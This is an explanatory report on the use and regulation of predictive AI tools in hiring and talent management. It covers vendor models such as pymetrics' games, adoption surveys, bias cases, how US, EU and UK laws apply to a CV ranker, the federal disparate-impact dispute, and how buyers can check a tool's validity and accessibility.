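# Ethical design of AI for talent management: what guidance on fairness, transparency and accountability asks of employers, and whether it works

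## What predictive tools do in hiring, promotion and performance management, and who writes the guidance

Talent management covers an employer's decisions about hiring, developing, promoting, rating and keeping staff. Employers have always based these decisions on partial information, such as a CV, an interview or a manager's opinion. Many now also use predictive tools, which are software that takes data about a person and returns a score, ranking or recommendation about how well that person would suit a job or how likely they are to leave one. Human resources (HR) analytics is the broader term for using data and statistical models to inform talent management decisions. Employers often buy predictive tools from specialist vendors.

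A score of this kind can determine whether anyone reads a person's application. Governments, regulators, professional bodies, standards organisations and campaigners have therefore written guidance on using the tools, and most of it rests on three principles. Fairness means a tool does not put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage. Transparency means people know about the tool and can find out how it affects them. Accountability means someone answers for the result.

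Much HR analytics involves no prediction. *People Analytics must benefit the people* (Loi, 2020), a report for the campaigning research organisation AlgorithmWatch, distinguishes four kinds: describing what happens (a chart of sick leave by department), explaining why it happened, predicting what will happen next (each employee's chance of resigning), and prescribing how to act (an instruction to offer one of them a pay rise). Loi found the last two kinds the most controversial and, in 2020, the least developed. The guidance mainly concerns these two.

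### How a tool turns past employees into a recommendation

To build a predictive tool, a vendor first needs examples of the outcome, or label, that the tool is supposed to predict. The label might be a past hiring decision, a performance rating, or whether someone stayed for a year. The vendor then collects measurable facts about each person, called features, from CVs, tests, games, recorded interviews or work records. A model learns which combinations of features go with the label and gives each new person a score. The vendor or employer sets a threshold, the score above which the tool recommends someone.

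Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied one such tool in live use in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Their records came from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games, and cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Suppose a graduate applies to one of those employers, such as a bank, for a job as an analyst. The bank has already chosen at least 50 people who do that job, and pymetrics has used their game results as positive examples. The negative examples are random profiles from pymetrics' own database. The label is therefore whether a person belongs to the bank's chosen group. It doesn't directly measure how well anyone does the job, but it reflects performance indirectly if the bank chooses its 50 best analysts. Choosing these employees is the main way the employer influences the model.

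The graduate follows a link and plays 12 or 16 games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, altruism and planning ability. The model turns the results into a score, *p*, between 0 and 1, which reflects how far the graduate's play resembles that of the bank's analysts rather than that of the random profiles. It is not the probability that the graduate will do the job well. The threshold is 0.5, so a graduate with a score of 0.47 gets "do not recommend", while applicants with 0.53 and 0.95 both get "recommend". Some employers prefer three colours or five bands, which keep more of the information in the score.

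If the tool doesn't recommend the graduate, a person at the bank probably won't look at the application. The average position drew 2,404 applications, and the tool did not recommend 41.8% of them, which leaves roughly 1,000 per position that a hiring manager is unlikely to open. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because nobody could feasibly read so many. They infer this from the volume, since their records contain the tool's recommendations but not the employers' final decisions. They also cite earlier research on smaller pools of applicants, in which recruiters still shortlisted people from the bottom half of the ranking 18% to 31% of the time. The effect of a threshold therefore depends a good deal on how many people apply.

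Pymetrics keeps the graduate's results for 330 days and reuses them whenever the same person applies through its platform. Some employers shared a model (Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company), so a second application could produce exactly the same score as the first. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the tool rejected 4% from all ten, more than one would expect if each employer had decided independently. Few people applied that often, as the average was 1.24 applications each. To simulate wider applications, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. A low score therefore showed a poor match with one employer's chosen staff, and other models often gave the same person a better score. The researchers did not test whether the games predict job performance.

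### The kinds of tool at each stage of employment

The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), a guide for organisations buying these tools, divides recruitment into sourcing, screening, interview and selection. At the sourcing stage, software drafts job descriptions, chooses who sees an advertisement and answers applicants' questions. Wording and targeting affect who applies, and so who is scored later, even though drafting involves no prediction about anyone. Screening tools score CVs and cover letters, or use tests and games, as pymetrics does. At interview, some tools only transcribe speech, while vendors claim that others can infer engagement or emotion from a candidate's face. An employer making its final selection may have several of these outputs, each from a different vendor.

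Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed how screening works. The developer has already trained the model on a vast amount of text, so the employer doesn't need a group of 50 current staff to train it on. A recruiter or vendor writes an instruction, supplies the job description and the CV, and asks for a mark out of ten or a ranking of all the applicants. Nobody has chosen a label that an outsider could inspect. The idea of a good candidate comes partly from the instruction and partly from patterns the model learned from its training text. Scores can change when someone rewords the instruction or the developer updates the model, and sometimes from one run to the next. The pymetrics models, by contrast, always gave the same result for the same games, which allowed Bommasani and colleagues to work out the results of applications that nobody had made.

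Applicants use language models too. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes applicants using AI to fit their CVs to job descriptions, and employers using AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to score and reject CVs before a person reads them. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (CIPD, 2026), a survey by the UK professional body for HR staff, found that 27% of organisations that had tried to recruit reported "excessive" use of generative AI by candidates. It also found that 58% of employers had received more applications from unsuitable people, while 33% had received more from suitable ones. Receiving more unsuitable applications gives employers a reason to want automatic screening, whether or not they have checked that it works.

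Tools used on existing staff usually take their labels from the employer's own records of ratings, promotions and resignations. Loi gives the example of the insurer AXA, whose "online career assistant" builds a skill profile from an employee's CV and matches it with open positions in the company. Other tools forecast who will leave, or plan a shop's schedule for the next day from each worker's predicted sales. The input data can go well beyond work output, and Loi mentions data from employer-sponsored fitness programmes, wearable cameras, and badges that sense social contact. Unlike job applicants, who submit a CV or play some games, employees may generate data all day without thinking of it as an assessment.

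### How many employers use these tools

The most detailed recent US figures come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the professional body for HR staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. In that survey, 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. In a later recap, SHRM (2026) reported that seven of the ten most common uses of AI in HR were in recruiting, including CV screening and matching candidates to jobs. Uses in talent management beyond recruiting were among the rarest.

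SHRM's report gives its sample as 1,908 people in the body and 1,722 in the note on method. SHRM did not weight the answers, so they describe its panel better than they describe American employers in general. The 27% also includes scheduling interviews and placing advertisements, so the share that scores applicants is presumably smaller. But the survey may miss some use of AI, because an HR officer who buys a games-based test may not think of it as AI.

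Bramwell, in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, reports a much higher figure than SHRM. In a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers for Resume Genius, a company that sells CV-writing software, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring and 35% used it to screen or rank applications. Much of the gap with SHRM probably comes from who answered and what they counted. A manager who asks a chatbot for interview questions can truthfully say the company uses AI in hiring, while a colleague in HR may know of no tool the company has adopted. The two surveys are much closer on screening, at 35% for Resume Genius and below 27% for SHRM.

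British employers seem to be adopting predictive tools slowly. According to Onrec's *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers*, CIPD's 2024 survey put the use of AI or machine learning in hiring at 31%, up from 16% in 2022. CIPD's 2026 survey still described the adoption of many recruitment technologies as fairly limited, with gradual growth in online tests and in applicant tracking systems, which store and sort applications. Employers have an even weaker basis for making forecasts about existing staff. The full report of the 2026 survey (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026) found that 36% of organisations collected no workforce planning data.

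Bommasani and colleagues open their paper with a version of the often-repeated claim that 90% of US employers screen applicants with algorithms. One source is a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture of "hidden workers", people whom hiring processes overlook. In a passage quoted in American City & County's *Recruiting ‘hidden workers’ can help public administrators fill vacancies, improve productivity*, the researchers wrote that more than 90% of employers used an automated system to filter or rank candidates. They were describing applicant tracking and recruitment management systems, which typically work from specific parameters. These could include a system that rejects everyone without a driving licence, which uses no label and no model. Such a rule can still shut out good candidates, which was the researchers' point. But the 90% covers filtering software of every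 kind, so quoting it as the share of employers using predictive models overstates that share by a wide margin.

The share of employers using these tools is a poor guide to how often applicants encounter them, because large employers receive far more applications and use more of the tools, often from the same few vendors. Bommasani and colleagues report that, as of May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

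### Why guidance appeared, and who writes it

Guidance writers most often cite the case of an Amazon tool that rated CVs from one to five stars. Reuters reported in October 2018 that an Amazon team had spent several years on the tool and had trained it on CVs sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a sports team or society, and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Engineers corrected for these terms but could not be sure that the model would not mark down CVs for others, and Amazon dropped the project. The company said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case showed a wide public that a model can disadvantage women even when its data has no field for sex, because the pattern was already in the company's past applications.

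The guidance that followed comes from several kinds of organisation with different aims. Government guides mostly help buyers of these tools. The UK government wrote its guide for non-technical readers after HR and recruitment organisations showed a need for clearer advice. It states that the guide is not legal advice and refers employers to regulators for the law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, explains what existing law requires of anyone who processes applicants' data. The ICO can also enforce that law, so employers have more reason to follow its guidance than a ministry's checklist.

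Professional bodies write for their own members. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), whose members design and study selection tests, explains how to show that a test measures something the job requires, and has extended this advice to AI-based assessments. CIPD and SHRM advise the HR staff who buy and run the tools.

Standards apply to organisations of every kind and were not written specifically for hiring. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The certificate covers the management process, so a certified vendor may still sell an unfair tool. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and has no certificate. It groups the work under four headings: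 govern, map, measure and manage.

Civil society organisations write guidance on behalf of the people these tools are used on. Loi, writing for AlgorithmWatch, interviewed trade union officials in Germany and Italy and at European level, then analysed 20 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Loi concluded that employers should go further than data protection law requires when they collect data on staff, and should monitor how a tool affects employees once it is in use.

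Loi also found that the guidelines had similar content under different structures, and the same is largely true of guidance on hiring. The UK government works from five principles, adding safety and the right to contest a decision to the three above. In practice they lead to a fairly short list of things to do and to ask for, most of which appear in its guide:

| Principle | What the employer does | What the employer asks the vendor for |
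|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Compares results by sex, ethnicity, age and disability, and repeats the comparison at intervals; offers another route to applicants whom the tool may disadvantage | A bias audit (a test of the tool's results by group) and accuracy figures for each group |
| Transparency | Tells applicants when and how it uses the tool | The type of model, the source and make-up of its training data, and its known limitations |
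| Accountability | Names the person who answers for the tool; assesses possible harm before buying; trains the staff who act on its results; gives applicants a way to challenge them | The vendor's own risk and data protection assessments |

Some of these requests are now legal duties. Since October 2026, for example, Connecticut has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring.

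Accountability is harder to establish than fairness or transparency. In the graduate's case, the bank picked the 50 analysts, pymetrics designed the games and recommended the threshold, and a recruiter decided not to open the file. Most recruitment guidance is written for buyers such as the bank. But the bank sees only its own applicants, so it cannot know that the same model has already screened out the graduate at another company.

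## Listing the tools in use and finding which rules apply

Most legal duties depend on which tool is used, how it is used, and where the people it is used on are. An employer therefore needs a list of its tools before it can work out what the law requires. The list has to show how staff use each tool as well as what the vendor calls it.

### Making the list

*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a briefing for Californian employers by the law firm CDF Labor Law, recommends that they list every system that "scores, ranks, flags, schedules, or evaluates workers", whether they built or licensed it. These include applicant tracking systems, performance management platforms and productivity monitoring software.

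Purchasing records are the obvious place to start, but they will miss some tools. A vendor may add a "match" percentage to an applicant tracking system the employer has owned for years, and recruiters may begin sorting by it without anyone deciding they should. A manager may paste CVs into a chatbot. Some British employers were running limited pilots, according to the ICO's *Key findings* on automated recruitment, and a pilot may never go through procurement. So whoever makes the list also has to look through each system's settings and ask recruiters how they get from applications to a shortlist.

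Tracing the applications for a recently closed vacancy helps identify the tools in use. If 2,000 people applied and the employer interviewed eight, it can check what removed the other 1,992 and at which step. If the applicant tracking system logs which files its users open, the employer can also count the applications that nobody opened.

For a company with offices in London, Dublin, New York, Chicago, Denver and Los Angeles, part of the finished list might look like this:

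| Tool | Output | Who acts on it | Where the jobs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking feature in the applicant tracking system | A rank from 1 to 2,000 | A recruiter reads the top 50 CVs; nobody opens the rest | All six offices |
| Eligibility questions on the application form | Pass or fail | The software rejects anyone who answers "no" | All six offices |
| General-purpose chatbot | A mark out of ten for each CV | One hiring manager drops the lowest marks | Dublin |
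| Call-centre dashboard | A weekly productivity score | Team leaders rely on it in disciplinary cases | Los Angeles |

The list needs to record both where the job is based and where the applicant lives, because some laws depend on one and some on the other. New York City's Local Law 144 uses both. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law's bias audit requirement depends mainly on the job. The law applies if the job is at an office in the city, even part of the time, or is fully remote but attached to an office there. The duty to notify candidates covers only those who live in the city. For a job in Manhattan, the company therefore needs an audit whoever applies, but it must notify an applicant who lives in Brooklyn and not one who lives in New Jersey.

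Colorado's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), protects job applicants who live in the state and anyone whom a company doing business there assesses for an opportunity in Colorado, such as a Texan applying to a Denver office.

The company should also record each tool's vendor and version number and the kinds of personal data it uses. Under the Colorado law, a rejected applicant can ask for the name, version and developer of the tool and the sources of the data. The employer must also keep its compliance records for at least three years. In the UK, stricter rules apply to a tool that uses "special category" data, which includes information on health and ethnicity.

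Employers listing their tools are most likely to make mistakes about who acts on the output. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and many of them thought a tool was only supporting a human decision when it was making the decision itself. *Recruitment Rewired* (2026), the law firm Kingsley Napley's summary of the ICO's work, advises employers to check how a tool operates before relying on a label such as "decision support", and to record the reasons for their classification. The ICO looked at employers' processes and did not measure what happened to applicants, so its evidence doesn't show how many people lost out through these mistakes.

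### One CV ranker under six sets of rules

The first tool on the list ranks 2,000 CVs against a job description, and the recruiter reads the top 50 and chooses eight people to interview. The vendor calls the product decision support because a person picks every interviewee. Whether it legally counts as decision support for a given applicant depends on whether the recruiter read their CV and on where they applied.

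**United Kingdom.** A solely automated decision is one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and is made without meaningful human involvement. Kingsley Napley thinks recruitment decisions are likely to have such an effect. The ICO looks for human involvement in each decision, about each candidate, at each stage of the process. The 50 people whose CVs the recruiter read probably had it, but the other 1,950 did not. On the ICO's approach, the company has therefore made 1,950 solely automated decisions, however carefully the recruiter read the other 50 CVs. The ICO saw the tension between speed and human involvement most clearly when employers were rejecting people. The company could ask staff to review all 2,000 applications, which would remove most of the reason for buying the ranker, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law requires.

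**New York City.** Local Law 144 covers a tool that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, helps an employer make employment decisions, and "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that last condition only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including human judgment. In the example, 1,950 CVs went unread solely because of their rank. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection treats screening as an employment decision, so the company needs a bias audit before it uses the ranker. The law would not apply if the recruiter read every CV and treated the rank as one minor consideration among several, or used the software only to search a CV database for people who had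 not applied.

This kind of test leaves employers to judge how heavily their own staff rely on a score. A company that overstates the recruiter's role can conclude that it has no duties, which is one reason to check the log of opened files before deciding whether the rule applies.

**European Union.** Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses that count as high-risk because of their purpose. The employment entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. It also covers systems for making decisions about terms of work, promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance. The CV ranker is therefore on the list even if the recruiter reads all 2,000 applications.

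An exception covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify. A system that profiles people never does. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as likely performance at work, so ranking candidates very likely counts.

The developer of the hiring manager's chatbot may never have intended it for recruitment. When a company repurposes a general system for a high-risk use, the Act can treat that company as the system's provider, with the heavier duties of a vendor. It therefore makes sense to find out about chatbots while making the list.

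**Colorado.** Senate Bill 26-189 applies when a tool's output "materially influences" an employment decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The Act lists ranking as one way an output can do this. The company's treatment of the 1,950 clearly meets this test. A tool used only to summarise or organise information for a human reviewer is exempt, as are advertising, search and routine scheduling. The employment law firm Littler reads the Act as covering both internal and external hiring, so an employer that ranks its own staff for a vacancy should apply the same test.

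It is harder to tell whether a ranking influenced a decision when the recruiter sees that someone ranked third, reads the CV and invites them to interview. Draft rules of 6 October 2026 from Colorado's Department of Law would presume material influence whenever the decision-maker has reviewed an output about the person and the outcome is consistent with it. The employer could rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information, or consistent use of a hard cut-off. Crenshaw (2026) objected to the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The presumption would apply even to a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool, so Crenshaw argues that it penalises accuracy and gives employers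 less reason to have people review anything.

That objection is right that agreement alone doesn't prove influence. But an applicant can't tell whether a recruiter agreed with the ranking or deferred to it, and the employer holds the records that could settle the question. Putting the burden of proof on the employer seems reasonable if the evidence needed for rebuttal is modest, such as a short note of the recruiter's reasons. Unlike the objectors, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

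**California.** The state's Civil Rights Council applies the existing ban on employment discrimination to automated systems, including those that only help a person decide, so its regulations cover the ranker whatever the recruiter does. The state's privacy regulations are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a commentary for a privacy professionals' association, explains that they cover only tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, and nobody did any of this for the 1,950.

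The privacy regulations apply only to businesses that have roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no size threshold and also covers non-profit organisations. California also requires businesses to offer an opt-out or a human appeal, except for a hiring tool that solely assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception would need evidence that the tool predicts job performance.

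**Illinois.** Public Act 103-0804, which amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, bars employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. It also bars them from using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group, and requires them to notify people that they are using AI for these purposes. The law has no test of how far a person relied on the tool, so in the Chicago office it applies whether or not the recruiter reads the top 50, although that reading could affect who gets the job.

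### Yes/no questions that reject people automatically

The second tool on the list asks applicants whether they have the right to work in the country and whether they hold a required licence, and automatically rejects anyone who answers "no". Employers call these "kill questions". The ICO takes the view that their outcome is not a decision in the data protection sense, because the software applies a fixed rule without considering or analysing the person's information.

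Failing a licence check is as final for the applicant as a low rank, but the two differ in where the judgment is made. A person at the company decided that the job needs a licence, and anyone can read that rule and argue with it. A model that predicts suitability from a CV makes a new judgment about each applicant, in a way few people can inspect. The ICO's reasoning would not extend to software that infers from a CV whether the applicant has "strong communication skills", even if it returns only a yes or a no.

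New York reaches a similar result by covering only tools that use machine learning or a comparable technique to generate a prediction or classification. Colorado had not settled the question when its draft rules went to a public hearing on 26 October 2026. The draft accepts consistently applied cut-offs as evidence against material influence, while Crenshaw wants the state to confirm that simple if-then rules fall outside the law from the start. "Top 50 only" does not seem to be a cut-off of this sort, because a person chose only the number and the model's ranking determined which 50 candidates passed.

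Yes/no questions still belong on the list. An unnecessary requirement, such as a driving licence for a desk job, can exclude disabled applicants more often than others. Ordinary discrimination law applies to such requirements whether or not the employer uses software.

### What is in force in December 2026

The dates have moved several times, and compliance guides from 2024 or 2025 are often wrong about them.

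| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In effect since January 2023; the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023 |
| California, civil rights regulations | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act amendment | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| UK, new rules on automated decisions | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California, privacy regulations on automated decisions | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
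| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | Applies from 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk employment systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 |

**The UK** has relaxed its law. Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation largely prohibited solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows them if the employer provides safeguards, including a way to challenge the result, though the old restrictions still apply to decisions that use special category data. This makes misclassifying a tool more serious. An employer that recognises its CV ranker as automated can usually keep using it lawfully, but one that wrongly calls it decision support will probably not have set up the safeguards. The ICO found this problem among the employers it spoke to, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting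 recruitment decisions that they could build on.

**The EU** has postponed parts of its AI Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note, mentions the political agreement that EU bodies reached on this in May 2026. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, and The National Law Review's report that month gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the first group of high-risk systems, which includes those for employment. The delay does not cover the Act's ban on inferring people's emotions at work, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons and has applied since February 2025. The ban therefore already applies to a Dublin employer whose interview software claims to detect enthusiasm from a candidate's face.

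**Colorado** replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The act would have required users of high-risk systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination from 30 June 2026. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new bill, told CBS News that the earlier law "was pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The new law no longer requires impact assessments, according to Goodwin. It still requires employers to give notice before use, provide a process for people who receive an adverse decision, and keep records.

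In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay even this narrower law, although on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as its start date. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the duties on notices, records and review, must adopt the detailed rules by the same day. The attorney general's department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw points out that this statement doesn't bind future enforcement, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, but Colorado employers would be unwise to count on having that time.

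**California** has added a law on discipline and dismissal, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. In October 2025 he had vetoed an earlier bill that, according to the trade publication HR Dive, would also have required employers to give workers advance notice of automated systems. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes a package that bans employers from "relying on AI to decide to fire someone", which is a little broader than the text of SB 947. Under the version published in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it *primarily*, a person must corroborate the output using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, and the employer cannot use an output that the person fails to corroborate.

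The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. Earlier drafts gave workers a right to sue for damages and covered "deactivation", the removal of a worker's access to a platform. The final law protects employees and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a penalty of $500 per violation. It does not cover hiring, so from July 2027 the Los Angeles call centre's productivity dashboard will need a different procedure from its CV ranker.

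### The federal dispute over disparate impact

The US has no federal hiring statute written for predictive tools. The main protection is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It prohibits disparate treatment, where an employer treats someone worse because of one of these characteristics, and some practices that have a disparate impact, the legal term for adverse impact from a rule that looks neutral. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for better jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and the company had not shown that either was related to job performance.

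Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a case now goes through up to three steps. The claimant identifies a practice and shows that it causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an available, less discriminatory alternative. Claims about predictive tools will usually take this form, since vendors rarely feed race or sex into a model deliberately.

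The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, removed from its website its 2023 guidance on assessing adverse impact in software and AI used to select staff. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact liability. That September the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told its staff in an internal memo to close pending charges based only on disparate impact.

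An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the 1991 provisions and people can still sue their employers under them. The order also did not withdraw the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which contain the four-fifths rule. Those agencies can rescind the Guidelines through their own procedures, so an employer should check the current federal regulations before citing them. Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the best-known official method for testing a selection tool, but would not change what a claimant has to prove in court.

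The order argues that disparate-impact liability works against equal treatment. If a difference in results between groups is enough to start a case, a cautious employer will try to avoid the difference, and the surest way is to consider race when choosing people. Critics' favorite example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted. Critics add that a gap in test results may reflect unequal schooling or experience, which an employer did not cause and can't repair when hiring.

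Supporters reply that disparate-impact doctrine forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer with evidence for its test can keep it. They also argue that a rule against intentional discrimination alone would be nearly useless for predictive tools. Nobody at Amazon set out to mark down women's CVs, and an applicant rejected automatically has no way to prove intent. The possibility of a disparate-impact claim gives employers a reason to look for disparities that only they and their vendors can find.

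Much of the disagreement depends on how hard it is to establish the job-relatedness defence in practice. If an employer can easily show that its tool predicts performance, it has little reason to manipulate its numbers. If validation is slow and its outcome uncertain, the employer has more reason to adjust results by group, although Title VII prohibits altering test scores or cut-offs by race or sex. Predictive tools probably make part of this work easier, because a vendor can rerun a model without a suspect feature and see how the results change, which nobody could do with an interviewer's judgment. Showing that the scores relate to the job still requires data on how people performed after being hired.

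The federal retreat makes little difference to the list of tools at the company with six offices. Illinois prohibits discriminatory effects whatever the EEOC does, California's civil rights regulations remain in force, and New York City still requires the audit. The change matters more to an employer that hires only in a state without its own rules on these tools. No regulator is now likely to ask that employer to compare selection rates, and the remaining legal pressure comes mainly from private lawsuits by applicants who may not know that a tool ranked them.

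## Checking before purchase that a tool predicts job performance

An employer that knows which rules apply to a tool still has to find out whether the tool works. The best time is before buying, when the vendor is keen to answer questions and nobody has missed out on a job because of a bad score. A bias test is not enough, because a tool that recommended applicants at random would recommend men and women at about the same rate but would not identify who can do the job.

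### What the UK government advises buyers to do

The UK government's guide separates the work an employer does before inviting bids from the work it does with possible suppliers. The employer first decides what the tool is for. Suppose a company wants a test for applicants to its call centre. If it only wants to save recruiters' time, it can count the hours saved, though it still needs to know that the tool isn't rejecting suitable applicants. If it wants staff who solve more callers' problems, it needs evidence that people who score well on the test do solve more of them. The company then decides what the tool should produce, such as a list of suitable candidates or a report on each one, and asks the staff who will use it what training they need.

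At this stage the government also recommends an impact assessment, a written analysis of the harm a tool could do and how the employer will reduce it. In the guide's example, an employer that wants software to write job descriptions consults potential applicants. They say non-inclusive wording might put them off jobs they are qualified for, so the employer has a trained member of staff review each description. Employers should repeat the assessment after the purchase, because the tool they bought may do more than the one they had in mind.

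A data protection impact assessment covers the risks to people's personal data, and the government treats it as compulsory for any AI system that uses such data. In the guide's example, an employer considering software that infers emotion from candidates' faces learns that applicants would not expect this use and may not want it, so it explains the software and lets them opt out. This example is weaker because nobody in it asks whether a face reveals how engaged a candidate is, although there is little or no scientific consensus that such inferences are valid, according to an annex to the same guide.

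When talking to suppliers, the employer should ask for a performance test. The guide describes a vendor that claims its interview transcription tool gets 97% of words right for native English speakers. The buyer asks for a test on a recorded interview with both native and non-native speakers, and sets a benchmark of 90%, the accuracy of its human transcribers. The tool achieves 95% at three times the speed of a person, and the buyer goes ahead.

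That result could still hide lower accuracy for non-native speakers. If native speakers supplied 80% of the words and the tool transcribed them with the claimed 97% accuracy, it was only 87% accurate for everyone else, which is below the benchmark. The buyer should ask for separate figures for each group of speakers. In another of the guide's examples, a buyer reads a transcription tool's model card, which is a standard summary of a model's uses, training data, performance and limits. The buyer learns from it that the tool does worse for people whose first language is Spanish or Portuguese, then buys the tool and has staff transcribe those people's interviews by hand.

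The government does not appear to have updated this advice. In January 2026 the web page for *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), a guide from the department DSIT, listed no change since 25 March 2024. The guide still refers employers to the old Article 22 rules on automated decisions, so its legal advice is more out of date than its questions for suppliers.

### Checking that disabled applicants can use the tool

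UK employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, and the government advises planning them before a tool goes live. Sometimes the employer can adapt the tool, for example by adding text-to-speech to a chatbot for a blind applicant. If no adjustment to the tool removes the disadvantage, the employer has to assess that person without the tool.

One buyer in the guide learns from a bias audit that a CV scoring system may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. It buys the system, but staff review the application of anyone who declares a disability. This protects only people who declare one, and some applicants won't do so before they have a job offer.

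Group statistics are also a poor way to find these problems, because disabilities differ so much that a vendor may have only a handful of test-takers with any particular one. An employer can learn more by going through the test task by task and asking what each one requires. A timed game meant to measure planning might also require fast, accurate mouse movements, so an applicant with a hand tremor would get a low planning score because of the tremor. Software that treats eye contact as a sign of engagement can similarly underrate some autistic candidates. Before buying the test, the employer can also ask people who use screen readers or other assistive technology to try it.

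American buyers can't rely on the vendor's word either. *AI in Hiring*, a note by the law firm Foley & Lardner, warns that employers still have their own duties under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) even if a vendor says its tool is "ADA-compliant". The employer may have to offer a different form of assessment.

### What counts as evidence that a score is valid

Employers can check a transcript against the recording, but they have no equivalent record for checking a prediction that someone will be good at a job. Validity is the degree to which a score predicts or measures something the job requires. Employers can establish it in several ways, and *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes the kinds of evidence that the US Uniform Guidelines accept.

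Content validation shows that the test resembles the work. For the call centre, this might be a simulated call with an angry customer, based on a study of what its staff do. Criterion validation shows that scores correlate with an outcome at work, such as the number of problems each person solves per hour. Construct validation shows that the test measures a trait, such as patience, and that the job requires that trait. This is the hardest of the three to establish, because patience has no agreed measure.

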